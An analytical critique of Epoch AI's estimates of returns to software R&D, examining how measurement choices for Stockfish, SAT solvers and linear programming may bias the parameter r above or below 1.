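| Domain | Growth in software efficiency | Central estimate of r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chess (Stockfish)** | 55% a year | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
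| **SAT solvers** | Doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| **Linear programming** | Doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| **Computer vision** | Doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| **Reinforcement learning** | Doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |

The chess interval here is calculated from the published standard error of 0.15. In Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, Erdil and colleagues give the chess estimate the most weight because they had 255 data points for Stockfish but only one average growth rate for each of the other domains. They describe the estimates above 1 as not statistically significant, although the paper's interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1.

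**Chess.** Erdil and colleagues converted Stockfish's Elo gains into efficiency with a single constant, equivalent to 99 points per doubling. The constant matches a rule from Stockfish's developers, reprinted in *Newer and older results showing the average depth for games* (2023), that a 1% speedup is worth 1.43 points in longer games and 2.10 in shorter ones. But the developers recommend the rule only for speedups below about 5%, and Erdil and colleagues applied their constant to gains of hundreds of points.

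In their model, r is inversely proportional to the number of points per doubling, so other values are easy to try.

| Elo points per doubling | r for Stockfish |
|---|---|
| **146 (rule for shorter games)** | 0.56 |
| **99 (used by Epoch AI)** | 0.83 |
| **70** | 1.17 |
| **50** | 1.64 |

The estimate of r exceeds 1 when a doubling is worth less than about 82 points, and time-odds matches suggest that a doubling has recently been worth much less than that. Stockfish 17 led Stockfish 14 by 72 points in one-minute games from balanced openings. Epoch AI's constant would convert that lead into a factor of 1.7, while the developers' time-odds matches implied a factor of about 16. Even if that extrapolated figure is much too high, the constant probably understates recent progress, which makes diminishing returns look too strong and r too low.

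Unbalanced openings would raise the estimate if they increased the measured gains but not the constant. Rating gaps inflated by self-play would also raise it, unless the test results behind the constant were equally inflated.

Erdil and colleagues measured research input by the number of tests run each day on Fishtest. Faster computers make more tests possible, so this measure includes some hardware progress. The estimate of r also depends on the method. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of testing gives r = 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full model.

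**SAT solvers.** The estimate of 3.54 depends on a software speedup that nobody measured. Erdil and colleagues inferred it from the SAT experiment's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. They took Moore's law to mean that hardware efficiency doubles every two years, which implies a software speedup of about 1,450 over 21 years. But Fichte and colleagues counted solved instances, and equal counts don't imply equal speedups.

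The hardware assumption probably makes r much too high. Koch and colleagues measured a 20-fold hardware gain over about 20 years on LP and network problems, which is a doubling every 4.6 years. If SAT solvers gained from hardware at that rate, and from software at the same rate, the simple ratio of growth rates would fall from 4.17 to about 1.8. Correcting the errors that Biere and colleagues found in the SAT experiment would instead raise r, because software would get more of the credit.

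**Linear programming.** The estimate for LP uses the algorithm factor of nine from Koch and colleagues. Several choices may have raised that factor:

- The LP instances came mostly from benchmarks that had troubled existing solvers, which Koch and colleagues say probably favours the new ones.
- The new virtual best solver chose from more programs than the old one.
- The new programs could use up to eight cores, so part of the hardware gain counts as software.

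Timeouts have little effect here, because both groups solved 56 of the 60 instances. But the factor understates progress because it leaves out problems too large for the old programs' memory. Replacing LP's factor of nine with MIP's factor of 50, and assuming the same growth in research input, would raise the simple ratio from 1.51 to about 2.7.

For these two solver domains, Erdil and colleagues measured research input by counting the authors who published on the subject. This count may miss much of the work behind commercial LP solvers, whose developers often don't publish their methods. The estimate of r is too high if this unpublished work grew faster than the number of authors, and too low if it grew more slowly.

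The intervals do not include most of these measurement errors, because the calculation treats each published growth rate as correct. Epoch AI adds that faster hardware may have enabled some software progress by letting researchers try more complex ideas. In that case, even a perfectly measured past r could be too high for a future in which software improves but hardware does not.
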